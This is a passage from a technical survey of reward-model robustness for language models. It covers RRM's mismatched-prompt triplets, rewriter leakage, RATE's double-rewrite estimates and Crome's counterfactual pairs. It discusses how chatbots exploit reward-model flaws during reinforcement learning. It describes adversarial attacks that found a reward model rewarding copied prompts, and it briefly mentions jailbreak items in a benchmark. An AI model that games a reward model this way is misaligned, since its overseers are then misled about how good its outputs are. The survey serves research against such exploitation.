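This result is unsurprising given how they built the data. In the altered pairs, a response with the planted phrase always beats one without it, so a model that detected only the phrase could raise the phrase's bonus without limit. In the full set of 15 triplets, before the filter, when only one response has the phrase, it wins only about 53% of the time, again counting ties as half, so the best bonus is 0.14 points.

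This experiment is still useful because every candidate answer addressed its instruction, so it shows that what the model learned from mismatched prompts carried over to matched ones. But a stock opening phrase is an easy case because it suits every prompt equally well. Bullet points suit a request for ten ways to save energy but look odd in a letter of condolence, so a reward model should score them differently depending on the prompt.

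### A bias that the ties cannot reach

Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim than their experiments support. They state as a proposition that if a reward model is trained on the original pairs and the new triplets, there is no arrow from A to C. They prove this by contradiction. If there were such an arrow, A would help predict the label even when the responses were known, or when S was known, and the labels on the new triplets rule this out.

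This argument has two gaps. Knowing both responses means knowing their lengths, so the first condition holds for length whether or not length affects the label. Second, the new triplets never compare two responses that both fit the prompt, a comparison that makes up nearly all of a reward model's work when it trains or filters a chatbot. Only the original pairs make that comparison, and they remain in the training data with the longer response winning 60% of the time.

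A small example shows how a bias can survive. One answer to the leap-year question is plain and correct, with a quality of 2. Another has bullet points and wrongly mentions the Moon, with a quality of 1. Both have a quality of 0 under the limescale prompt. A reward model that adds a bonus of 1.5 for bullets might do so under every prompt, or only when the response is on topic.

| Scoring rule | Leap-year prompt: plain / bulleted | Limescale prompt: plain / bulleted |
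| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality plus bonus, always | 2 / 2.5 | 0 / 1.5 |
| Quality plus bonus, only if on topic | 2 / 2.5 | 0 / 0 |

Both rules give the wrong answer the higher score under the leap-year prompt. If the bonus always applies, the model also gives the bulleted answer an 82% probability of being preferred under the limescale prompt. The label there is a tie, so the loss is 0.95. Training on the tie reduces the bonus, and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the bonus is zero. Because the same bonus applies under both prompts, the correct leap-year answer wins by 2 to 1 once the bonus is gone.

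In practice the original pairs still reward the favoured style, so the ties reduce the bonus but do not eliminate it. If the favoured style wins 60% of the original pairs, a model that detects only style would end up with a bonus of 0.20 with one tie per original pair, and 0.06 with six.

If the bonus applies only to on-topic responses, the tie has no effect, because both answers already score 0 under the limescale prompt and the loss is at its minimum whatever the size of the bonus. Triplets with one on-topic response push the bonus slightly upwards, since a bulleted answer that fits the prompt should beat one borrowed from another prompt, and a larger bonus makes it win by more. The model can therefore fit every new label and still score the bulleted answer about the Moon higher.

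The same model would also pass a test for bias that Liu and colleagues propose, because it would have no preference between two responses paired with an unrelated prompt.

A large neural network could learn either rule or something in between. A pairwise model reads the prompt alongside both responses, so it could easily check the topic first. The planted phrase and the much shorter best-of-N answers suggest that a good part of the bias in Liu and colleagues' ordinary model did not depend on the prompt. The length result is harder to interpret because the filtered data favoured shorter responses. A reward model could have learned a new preference for brevity that partly cancelled its old preference for length.

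Style-swapped pairs avoid the difficulty because both versions answer the same prompt. A tie label on such a pair acts directly on the relevant style bonus under either scoring rule.

### Learning relevance

Random responses from other prompts may be so easy to spot that they mainly teach a reward model to check for relevance. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tried to fool it with responses borrowed from other prompts. An attempt succeeded if the model scored the borrowed response higher while a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which stood in for human judgment, scored it lower. No attempt succeeded on any of the 128 prompts.

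Such pairs have little influence on training. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes two scores apart with a force of σ(−g), where g is the chosen response's lead. The force is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.007 when an on-topic response leads by five points, so a pair with that lead hardly changes how the model scores style, whatever the two responses look like. This is why Liu and colleagues needed the filter, and their method probably depends on how many hard cases the filter can find. A triplet can pass the filter even if the model ranks it correctly, as long as the model's confidence is below 80%.

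The gain on Chat Hard is consistent with the model judging relevance better. Some Chat Hard items come from LLMBar, where the wrong answer may be a polished reply to a slightly different instruction. A model that has learned to prefer the response that fits the prompt would do better on these items even if its preference for polish were unchanged. The off-topic pairs of Park and colleagues were harder training examples for judging relevance, because the instructions in them were more alike than two random prompts usually are.

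A reward model's preference for relevant responses can also be exploited. Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. They found that a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model gave high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt. A prompt-free artifact can't explain those scores, because the text scores highly only under the prompt it copies. In RRM's data, the response that matches the prompt always beats the one that doesn't, but no example teaches a model that a copy of the prompt is a bad match. Bukharin and colleagues attacked reward models trained in other ways, so it is unknown whether an RRM would also score copied prompts highly.

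### Reinforcement learning with RRM

Liu and colleagues did not use their reward model for reinforcement learning, where a chatbot can learn to exploit a flaw in the reward model over thousands of training steps. Two other groups did use reinforcement learning, with different results.

Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reward models and tracked the quality of its answers, as graded by other models. For RRM, they tried adding mismatched triplets equal to two, three and five times the original data, and judged it "quite a strong baseline". Their own method was more stable. It added about 1,000 of the responses they had found by attacking the reward model, each labelled as worse than an ordinary answer. With the resulting reward model, Llama kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. They attributed the method's advantage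 over RRM to the difficulty of the examples, and noted that developers could combine the two methods.

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, RRM made almost no difference. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's. The win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps with the ordinary reward model and at 49.2% after 576 steps with RRM, so it began to decline slightly sooner with RRM.

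The two groups used different data and chatbots, so their results could disagree for many reasons. One possible reason is the amount of training. Sun and colleagues report training their reward models for 2,000 steps, and if they trained the RRM for the same number, mismatched triplets will have replaced some ordinary pairs. Bukharin and colleagues instead tuned the number of triplets. Both results are weak evidence about style, because neither group reports how the length or formatting of answers changed under RRM.

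### Comparing scores across prompts

Shen and colleagues had found that reward models could not identify which of two similar questions a response belonged to. RRM's triplets do not necessarily fix this, because both responses in a triplet appear under the same prompt. If a model scores each response separately, adding any number c(x) to every score under prompt x leaves these comparisons unchanged, so the data do not require the leap-year answer to score higher under its own prompt than under the limescale prompt.

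This freedom does no harm in best-of-N sampling, where every candidate answers the same prompt, but it matters when a developer uses scores to filter a dataset that covers many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show this in *Poolwise*. They trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on human ratings from 0 to 4. The first learned to match the average rating of the responses to each prompt, while the second learned only the differences in rating between responses to the same prompt. The second was slightly better at ranking responses to a single prompt (76.1% accuracy versus 75.3%). But when they used each version to select the top-scoring 30% of responses across all prompts, the responses selected with the first version were rated 0.12 points higher.

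Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also paired responses with the wrong prompts, rescored them, and measured how far the scores fell. Of the nine scorers they compared, the one whose scores fell most did not select the most helpful responses, so sensitivity to a wrong prompt is evidently different from the ability to judge responses to the right one.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) address the same weakness in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. They point out that ordinary training can widen the gap between two scores by teaching a model to tell the responses apart without regard to the prompt. They estimate how much of each gap comes from the responses alone and use that estimate to prioritise training pairs, instead of adding mismatched triplets. This keeps the original labels, but it can only choose among pairs already in the dataset.

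### Prompt-free qualities that matter

The causal graph treats everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artifact. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is too broad, since safety should count under any prompt. Their rules label a safe response and a dangerous one as equally good if neither fits the prompt. They also rank a rejected response that gives dangerous instructions above a harmless answer to a different question.

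Factual accuracy raises a similar problem. If one answer explains leap years correctly and the other wrongly attributes them to the Moon, the two tie under the limescale prompt. That label is reasonable if only usefulness to the person asking matters, but a developer may still want a reward model to prefer true statements to false ones.

The measured effect on safety was better than these examples suggest. Accuracy on RewardBench's Safety section rose by five points in the larger Gemma model and by eight in the version by Sun and colleagues, and stayed the same in the smaller Gemma model. Many safety items depend on whether a chatbot should refuse a request, and a model that attends more closely to the prompt may be better at telling a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous. Liu and colleagues propose running a separate safety model over the winning responses, or having a language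 model check the new labels against written rules on safety, style and factual accuracy, but they do neither in their experiments.

They also suggest matching the artifacts of the two responses when building a pair, which random shuffling does only on average. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call this kind of augmentation coarse, although they also use ties under irrelevant prompts, with rewritten answers. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes the causal approach as limited to the existing preference data, and generates new examples instead. Shuffling can put a long response beside a short one, but a developer needs a rewriter to produce a short version of the long response.

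## The marks a rewriter leaves on its text, 2024 to 2026

A rewriter usually changes more than the developer asked for. If a developer asks GPT-4o to make a film review more positive, it may also correct the spelling. A reward model might then score the review higher because of the tone, the spelling or both.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to separate the change a developer asks a rewriter to make from the other changes that come with it. The researchers posted the method in October 2024 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They used it to measure how strongly existing reward models respond to attributes such as length and sentiment, and did not train any reward models.

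The same problem arises in training. If a rewriter repeatedly makes the same off-target changes and the rewritten response always has the same label, a reward model can learn to recognise rewritten text and score it higher or lower for that alone, which is called rewriter leakage.

### One rewrite or two

Reber and colleagues wanted to measure the causal effect of length on a reward model's score, which is how much the score would change if a response were longer and otherwise identical. Subtracting the average score of short responses from the average score of long ones doesn't isolate this effect, because the difference also reflects everything that correlates with length in the data. No dataset contains both versions of a response, so they asked GPT-4o to write the missing one, changing only the length.

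Let Re(y, 1) be the rewriter's long version of response y, and Re(y, 0) its short version. The single-rewrite estimate compares an original with its rewrite, always subtracting the short version's score from the long version's:

- Short original: r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, y)
- Long original: r(x, y) − r(x, Re(y, 0))

In both cases only one of the two responses has been through the rewriter. The double-rewrite estimate replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite, which restores the original length:

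- Short original: r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))
- Long original: r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0))

Suppose extra length raises a score by 0.1, and the rewriter's polish, such as better spelling and tidier formatting, raises it by 0.4. A short original scores 2.0, and an otherwise identical long original scores 2.1.

| Original | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
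| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, 2.0 | Long, 2.5 | Short, 2.4 | 2.5 − 2.0 = +0.5 | 2.5 − 2.4 = +0.1 |
| Long, 2.1 | Short, 2.4 | Long, 2.5 | 2.1 − 2.4 = −0.3 | 2.5 − 2.4 = +0.1 |

A single rewrite makes the estimate 0.4 too high or 0.4 too low, depending on the direction. Using two rewrites makes it correct in both directions because both responses then have the rewriter's polish.

Averaging over equal numbers of short and long originals would cancel the two single-rewrite errors, but only if both groups gain equally from polishing. They won't if, say, the short originals have more typos.

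### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide the features of a response into three groups: the target attribute W, features Z that the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and features ξ that it might change, such as spelling. Their proof rests on two assumptions:

1. **Off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.** After any rewrite, ξ is a random draw from the same distribution, whether the rewriter lengthened the response or shortened it.
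2. **Off-target changes add to the reward without interacting with the other features.** The reward splits into two parts, r = g(x, W, Z) + h(x, ξ).

Take a long original, and let ξ′ be the changeable features after the first rewrite and ξ″ those after the second. The double-rewrite difference is

[g(x, 1, Z) + h(x, ξ″)] − [g(x, 0, Z) + h(x, ξ′)].

Since ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, the two h terms have the same average and cancel. That leaves g(x, 1, Z) − g(x, 0, Z), the effect of length alone. With a single rewrite, the first h term would depend on the original's spelling and formatting and would generally not cancel.

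The theorem also requires that rewards are bounded and that the examples are drawn independently from a population with both long and short responses. The double-rewrite estimates for long originals, short originals and the two combined are then unbiased, and their error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples.

Reber and colleagues present these assumptions only as sufficient conditions, and a real rewriter could easily violate them. If each rewrite added another 0.4 of polish, two rewrites would give −0.3 from the short original and +0.5 from the long one. A developer would notice that disagreement, but would have more trouble noticing a rewriter that added 0.4 of polish when lengthening and 0.2 when shortening, because both directions would then give +0.3.

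### Tests with a known answer

To test the method on an attribute whose true effect they knew, Reber and colleagues chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change how each review began.

In one example, a review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. The estimated effect of the vowel is therefore −2.0 if the original is compared with the first rewrite, but zero if the two rewrites are compared. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero as the share of typos rose, while the double-rewrite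 estimate stayed near zero. Averaging the single-rewrite estimate over both directions could not remove the bias, because only one group had typos to correct.

In another review, GPT-4o tidied the first sentence, which it had to rearrange, but left the typos in the rest. That doesn't fit the first assumption, that typos in the original don't affect typos in the rewrite. The comparison was still fair because the second rewrite kept the same typos.

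For the second test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, since length should hardly affect its scores. Across samples of about 9,000 reviews, they raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100% and lowered the share for negative reviews to match. The naive estimate of the effect of length changed sharply. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed steady.

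A third test measured how helpfulness affected the scores of ArmoRM, an open reward model, as helpful answers became increasingly complex. Both rewriting methods gave fairly stable estimates, and two rewrites were somewhat steadier than one. The second rewrite thus made a large difference in the test with planted typos and a small one in the other tests. Most responses in preference data come from language models and contain few typos, so rewriting them probably causes subtler off-target changes.

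### Estimates for real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several leading reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. The researchers suggest that the length bias found in such models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation.

One of these models was Park and colleagues' merged reward model, which had improved greatly on their own test of length bias. By the double-rewrite estimate, its improvement over the existing model was smaller than the naive comparison suggested, and it may have acquired a penalty for complexity.

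The appendix lists ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations by Reddit users. The originals score between 0.08 and 0.14. Averaged over the eight, the estimated effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. The four short originals gained 0.025 on average after GPT-4o lengthened and then shortened them, while the four long ones lost 0.009 after it shortened and then lengthened them. The short answers had more to gain from a rewrite because some were sloppily written, including one that began without a capital letter.

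Eight answers are too few to say how large the effect of length is. "Short" is also a loose target, so an answer may not return to its original length. The method measures the effect of the changes GPT-4o makes when asked for a longer answer. A reward model might respond weakly to those changes and still score answers higher for the extra detail that a chatbot adds unprompted.

Some attributes don't suit the method at all. One text in the data was a neutral question about whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares, so it had no sentiment to restore. GPT-4o made it positive and then negative, and the final version described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

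### Changes that recur

An off-target change causes leakage only if it recurs often enough for a reward model to learn it. Reber and colleagues list ten examples of GPT-4o rewriting text from a set of assistant conversations to change its sentiment. In two of them, GPT-4o added "Certainly!" to the start of the first rewrite, and the word remains in the second.

Broader changes of tone also recur. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used classifiers that guess an author's traits from a text, and examined which guesses changed after a language model had rewritten it. The new guesses tended towards older authors (a large shift of 1.09 standard deviations) with stronger moral concerns (a moderate shift of 0.61). Each measurement came from a training run of a classifier, so the figures show that the shifts are consistent, not how much any one text changed. *CLEAR* (2025),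 a study of how language models rewrite arguments, raises the concern that, because language models tend to write more positively than people do, a rewriter could turn an argument against something into one in favour.

A rewrite also keeps many marks of its source. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) tested classifiers that identify which language model wrote a response. After GPT-4o mini paraphrased the responses, the classifiers were still right 91.4% and 92.2% of the time for two groups of models, and 71.7% for a third. Paraphrasing both responses in a pair therefore can't hide where they came from. Leakage requires a slightly different ability, telling a rewrite from its original. BERT could usually do that with the human-edited film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues, and a modern reward model starts from a far more capable language model.

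### Whether models favour machine text

The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a style also reward it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared the scores of language-model judges with reference judgments and found that the judges overrated their own responses. For example, Llama-3.1-8B overrated its translations from German by 2.5% when it compared them with those of Qwen2.5-7B. Larger models had less of this bias.

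*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that a language-model judge rated human-written documents no more relevant to a search query after a language model had rewritten them. Polish probably affects relevance ratings less than ratings of general quality, so this result may not carry over to reward models.

The closest evidence on reward models is in *One Bias After Another* by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026). They examined five, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and found that the models raise or lower a response's score according to how closely it resembles the writing of particular language models. They also cite a finding by Malik and colleagues that reward models rank responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher.

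Fein and colleagues tried to correct several biases in reward models by finding the direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to each bias, then removing the activations' component along it. This worked for length, expressions of uncertainty and answer order, but not for sensitivity to a particular language model's style. If rewriter leakage behaves the same way, it will be easier to prevent in the training data than to remove later. However, the study does not show that rewritten training pairs caused the sensitivity to style. Reward models could also learn it from ordinary preference data if some language models' answers win more often than others'.

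Researchers still measure biases with single rewrites. For their length test, Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct expand its own correct maths answers from an average of 171 words to 477. They then compared how often reward models preferred each version to a wrong answer. Only the expanded version had been rewritten, so part of any difference could come from changes other than length. This risk is smaller than with human text, because the same model wrote the originals.

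### When the rewrite always loses

A reward model can lower its training loss by rewarding the rewriter's style if the rewrite wins in every constructed pair, or by penalising that style if the rewritten response always loses. Park and colleagues' pairs allowed a reward model to penalise GPT-4's style in this way.

Ordinary preference pairs do little to prevent either. When neither response resembles the rewriter's work, a bonus for the rewriter's manner changes neither score and so does not affect the loss. Ordinary pairs matter only if one response shares that manner, for example because the same language model wrote it. Otherwise the constructed pairs alone determine the bonus, and, as with length, its best value depends on how often the rewrite wins. If a reward model could detect nothing else, the best value would be zero when the rewrite won half of the constructed pairs and −0.69 points,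 a penalty, when it won a third. If the rewrite never won, a larger penalty would always lower the loss further.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on pairs in which the rewritten response was always the rejected one. To discourage jargon, for instance, they took preference pairs without jargon and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, leaving the chosen response unchanged. A reward model can fit these pairs by penalising jargon, GPT-4o's style, or both. Very few pairs might be enough to teach it to penalise GPT-4o's style, just as very few were enough for Zhang and colleagues to create a preference for bold type.

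Their evaluation would not have revealed such a penalty, because they built their test pairs with double rewrites, and both texts in each pair therefore had the marks of GPT-4o's rewriting. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, which makes serious damage unlikely, but RewardBench does not compare originals with GPT-4o's rewrites of them.

A developer could test for leakage directly by having the same rewriter change an attribute of ordinary responses and then change it back. Two reward models, one trained on the constructed pairs and one trained without them, would then score the original and rewritten responses. If the first model favoured the originals more than the second did, the difference would be evidence of leakage.

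The harm would depend on how the developer used the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, all the candidates come from one chatbot and probably have similar styles, so a penalty would lower their scores by similar amounts. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot could raise its score by moving away from the rewriter's style, including the correct spelling and tidy layout that most users want.

### Keeping the label uninformative

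The most direct defence is to put both responses through the rewriter. In the leap-year example, the developer would ask for a bulleted version, then a plain version of that, and train on those two without the original. Both would have the rewriter's polish, so the label could not depend on it. Double rewriting is fairly inexpensive, and Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to do it for 25,000 film reviews. But each rewrite is another chance to lose meaning. Their experiments support double rewriting for measuring reward models but do not test it for training them.

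Another defence is to make the rewritten response the preferred one in half of the pairs. Srivastava and colleagues use a rewriter to improve rejected responses and to worsen chosen ones. The rewrite wins in the first kind of pair and loses in the second, so equal numbers of each don't train the reward model to favour or penalise the rewriter's overall style. Like averaging single-rewrite estimates over both directions, this works fully only if the rewriter makes the same off-target changes in both directions. For example, a rewriter might tidy the layout more when it adds facts than when it removes them.

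Filtering can also upset the balance between pairs in which the rewrite wins and pairs in which it loses. Srivastava and colleagues use the same filter as RRM, which keeps only the pairs that are hard for an ordinary reward model to rank. If that model scores the rewriter's polish highly, it will easily rank improved responses above their originals but have more trouble ranking worsened ones below theirs. The filter would then keep more of the pairs in which the rewrite loses.

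Labeling an original and its rewrite as a tie directly discourages leakage, because a bonus for the rewriter's manner, by itself, makes their scores unequal and raises the loss. But a reward model can satisfy the tie with two biases that cancel. Let s be its bonus for bullets and m its bonus for the rewriter's manner. A tie between a plain original and a bulleted rewrite requires s + m = 0, so a bonus of 0.4 for bullets and a penalty of 0.4 for the rewriter's manner would fit. A tie between a bulleted original and a plain rewrite requires s = m. Both conditions hold only if s = m = 0, so the developer needs to add bullets to some responses and remove them from others.

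Srivastava and colleagues also use their rewrites in ties, most of which pair a response with its rewrite under an irrelevant prompt. Like the ties in RRM, these can't remove a bonus that the reward model gives only to on-topic responses. They also tried ties under the original prompt, in which the rewriter gives the losing response the content of the winning one. They argue that these ties can offset biases from earlier rewrites.

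Every version of their reward model with ties did better on average than the version without, on both RewardBench and reWordBench. This is evidence that the ties helped, but it doesn't show that they reduced leakage. For example, reWordBench's paraphrasing tests reword both responses, so a bias for or against machine paraphrases would largely cancel out.

### Changing the rewriter

Using several rewriters should make any one rewriter's style a weaker clue, although habits they share would remain. Srivastava and colleagues provide a partial test, because they repeated their experiment with Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model, in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows their reward model's lead over RRM in percentage points.

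| Rewriter | Lead on RewardBench | Lead on reWordBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 2.6 | 3.2 |

They take this as a sign that the method's strength comes from its causal design and not only from the rewriter's knowledge. The method still beats RRM, but its lead falls by half or more, so the choice of rewriter evidently matters. Gemma also chose which qualities to improve or worsen, so the difference may not come from the rewriting itself. Each dataset had a single rewriter, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixing rewriters would help.

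A developer can instead give the rewriter a narrower task. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for finding out what a reward model rewards, first checks whether a feature is relevant to a response and locates the evidence for it. It then asks GPT-5-mini to add or remove the feature with as small an edit as possible. Smaller edits make off-target changes less likely, and testing both the addition and the removal of a feature helps expose any that remain.

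Editing with fixed rules avoids a language model's habits, such as correcting spelling unasked or adding "Certainly!". In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit responses with programs that remove Markdown, repeated sentences, filler and stock phrases. An edited response must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original (85% for mathematics and 75% for code), and mathematics and code must also keep every number. But the rules mostly remove text, which leaves its own recognisable mark, and they can't write the fuller or friendlier version of an answer that some style-swapped pairs need.

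Liu, Miao and colleagues use the edited responses mainly to set how much weight each ordinary pair gets in training. They replace the chosen response with its edited version and measure how much its lead over the rejected response changes. If the lead depends heavily on surface features, they give the pair less weight, as little as a tenth of the usual amount. This raised accuracy on the Hard split of RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

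They also trained on the edited pairs directly, always labelling the edited response the winner. The smaller model averaged 74.9% on three benchmarks when it used the edits only for weighting, 74.4% when the edited pairs had a small weight in the loss, and 73.8% when they had a larger one. Ordinary training gave 71.9%. Leakage may explain the decline from 74.9%, since a model can fit these pairs partly by rewarding text without formatting. However, the differences are small, and the experiment did not include a version in which the edited response lost as often as it won.

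## Degrading and upgrading content on purpose, 2025

A reward model that gives every response the same score has no style bias, but it is useless. Developers who train a reward model to ignore style (invariance) therefore also have to train it to notice changes in content (sensitivity).

A milder version of the problem can arise in ordinary training. If a reward model has learned to treat the amount of detail as a stand-in for quality, training it on ties between a detailed answer and a bare one will lower the weight it gives to detail. It will then get worse at recognising the more complete of two answers, unless other pairs teach it to judge the details themselves.

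*Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that two process reward models, which score the reasoning in a worked solution, were largely unaffected by changes in style but did not reliably penalize bad reasoning. Rewording or padding a solution usually changed their scores by less than 0.1. When the reasoning was corrupted, the Qwen model's scores dropped by a full point on some solutions but stayed high on many others, while the Skywork model's penalties were weaker overall. The Qwen model also mostly failed to detect when a solution belonged to a different question.

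In June 2025 Srivastava and colleagues published Crome (Causally Robust Reward Modeling), which trains reward models to be sensitive to specific qualities of an answer. A rewriter changes one quality at a time, making good answers worse and poor answers better.

### How Crome builds its pairs

Crome divides the features of an answer into causal attributes, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which only tend to accompany good answers in the data. RRM had counted anything that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artifact. Crome doesn't need a list of spurious attributes. It uses a language model to identify the causal ones for each question, so layout can be causal if the user asked for a table.

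The method has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a question with its chosen and rejected answers. It names five attributes that matter for judging an answer, with importance weights that add up to 1. (The training loss doesn't use the weights.)
2. For each attribute, it lists five things that would strengthen or weaken an answer in that respect.
3. It rewrites the rejected answer five times, improving one attribute each time, and the chosen answer five times, worsening one attribute each time. The prompt tells it to preserve everything else.
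4. A language model checks each rewrite. It fails any that barely changed the intended attribute or that changed another one.

Each rewrite forms a pair with its own original. An improved answer beats the original, and the original beats a worsened answer.

Srivastava and colleagues started from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs and made ten rewrites per pair, or about 600,000 in total. They put the cost at $120, compared with $300 for training an RRM. They also added tie pairs, mostly under irrelevant prompts, and then applied RRM's filter. The final training set was about 3.5 times the size of the original data. The June version reports about one tie pair per original example before filtering, while the ICLR 2026 version reports about ten. The checks and the filter removed about 77% of the new pairs if the June figure is right, or about 88% if the ICLR figure is right.

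### One question and its ten rewrites

One example in the appendix begins with a request for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The chosen answer is a table covering greenhouse gases and land use, with an explanation of how each warms the planet. The rejected answer has a similar table with less explanation and ends by referring the reader to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist.

| Attribute (weight) | Chosen answer made worse | Rejected answer made better |
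| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (0.30) | False mechanisms, such as gases that "make the sky brighter" | Adds that the gases trap heat and that dark surfaces absorb more sunlight |
| Completeness (0.25) | Empty description column | Adds heat trapping, an example and a closing caveat |
| Clarity (0.20) | No explanation of how either cause leads to warming | Adds heat trapping, an example and a definition of albedo |
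| Format (0.15) | Running text instead of a table | Adds an introductory sentence |
| Conciseness (0.10) | The same table with padding and repetition | Drops the table's header row |

The attributes are hard to separate. Three of the five improved answers add the same fact, that greenhouse gases trap heat. All five also drop the reference to the missing table, although the accuracy prompt didn't require it. Dropping the reference improves the answer, so the label on the accuracy pair is still right, but the pair no longer isolates accuracy. The checker passed the accuracy rewrite anyway, and of all ten rewrites it failed only the more concise version.

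The chosen answer also contains the false statement that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, when it usually reflects more. The accuracy rewrite replaced this with another false statement, that the land becomes smoother. The rewriter added enough other errors to make the label correct, but in general a "worsened" answer is worse only if the rewriter damaged something that was right.

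The padded answer has much the same content as its original and always loses. The two are therefore close to a flipped pair against length, even though Srivastava and colleagues say their method never alters spurious features directly. Such pairs may not be rare, since Gemini's attributes include conciseness for three of the ten other questions whose attributes the paper lists.

### Gains and losses on RewardBench

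The table gives accuracy (%) for reward models trained from Gemma-2-9b-it, averaged over three training runs. Each cell lists the ordinary model, then RRM, then Crome.

| RewardBench section | Pairwise model | Bradley-Terry model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 97.90 / 97.12 / 97.54 | 97.26 / 97.21 / 96.28 |
| Chat Hard | 63.64 / 71.05 / 72.30 | 58.85 / 69.15 / 65.83 |
| Safety | 77.48 / 74.70 / 87.14 | 69.30 / 73.13 / 84.05 |
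| Reasoning | 85.88 / 87.27 / 94.39 | 91.17 / 94.35 / 95.70 |
| Average | 81.22 / 82.54 / 87.84 | 79.14 / 83.46 / 85.46 |

Crome's averages varied by less than 0.3 points between runs, so random variation in training does not explain its lead. About two-thirds of its pairwise lead over RRM remained when the researchers left out the tie pairs, so most of that lead comes from the edited content.

The gains are mainly in Safety and Reasoning. Crome beat RRM on both in all six settings tested, which were the two designs with three base models each. On Chat Hard it did worse than RRM in three of the six, including the Bradley-Terry model above, where it scored 65.83% against RRM's 69.15%. RRM probably has an advantage there because its mismatched prompts train it to judge relevance.

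Crome was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Among pairwise models, accuracy was 74.55% for the ordinary model, 75.20% for RRM and 74.02% for Crome. Among Bradley-Terry models, it was 74.60%, 74.75% and 74.00%, respectively. Crome may have lost accuracy because style helps predict UltraFeedback's labels and Crome relies on it less, but differences this small could also be noise.

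Crome's results on RewardBench 2 were more mixed. It scored 63.56% overall, ahead of RRM (61.97%) and the ordinary model (57.97%), with its largest gains in factuality and safety. But it did worse than the ordinary model on mathematics (61.75% against 63.93%) and on following precise instructions (31.87% against 33.75%). Its large gain on the older benchmark's Reasoning section evidently doesn't extend to all mathematics.

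Crome also helps less when the original data are better. With 20,000 examples from the Skywork collection instead of UltraFeedback, it averaged 90.4% on RewardBench, compared with 88.6% for RRM. This 1.8-point lead is about a third of its lead on UltraFeedback.

### Altered test items

Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench from its published description because the original data weren't public. On the altered items, the ordinary pairwise model scored 59.97%, RRM 64.68% and Crome 72.71%. The Bradley-Terry versions scored 61.48%, 65.69% and 69.81%, in the same order.

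Much of this gain has little to do with style. The researchers break down one comparison in which Crome led RRM by an average of 9.1 points across 23 transformations. Four of these put a jailbreak, a text meant to make a chatbot abandon its safety rules, before a dangerous request. Crome led by 28, 50 and 51 points on three of the jailbreaks and by 2 points on the fourth. Together, the four account for 5.7 of the 9.1 points. Over the other 19 transformations, Crome's lead averaged 4.2 points. It was 24.5 points when the formats of right and wrong maths answers were swapped, and 5.6 points for paraphrases. Crome did 31 points worse than RRM when the losing program was appended to the winning one.

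The researchers also report what percentage of its RewardBench accuracy each model loses on the altered items. Among the pairwise models, the ordinary one lost 21.75%, RRM 21.54% and Crome 19.78%. The Bradley-Terry models lost 19.75%, 20.77% and 18.82%, in the same order. These differences are small. Crome does better on altered items mostly because it does better on unaltered ones, so the benefit looks more like sensitivity than invariance. A measure of invariance such as this percentage can mislead when used alone, since a model that guessed at random would lose nothing.

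Another test used 1,105 RewardBench items whose correct answer is at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one. The ordinary model was right on 65.25% of them, RRM on 68.60% and Crome on 83.08%. On items with a gap of at least 100 tokens, Crome scored 83.24%. Crome's higher accuracy could reflect a weaker preference for length, but better judgment of safety would also raise it. For example, when a user asks how to plan a kidnapping, the correct answer is a one-line refusal and the wrong one is a long list of steps.

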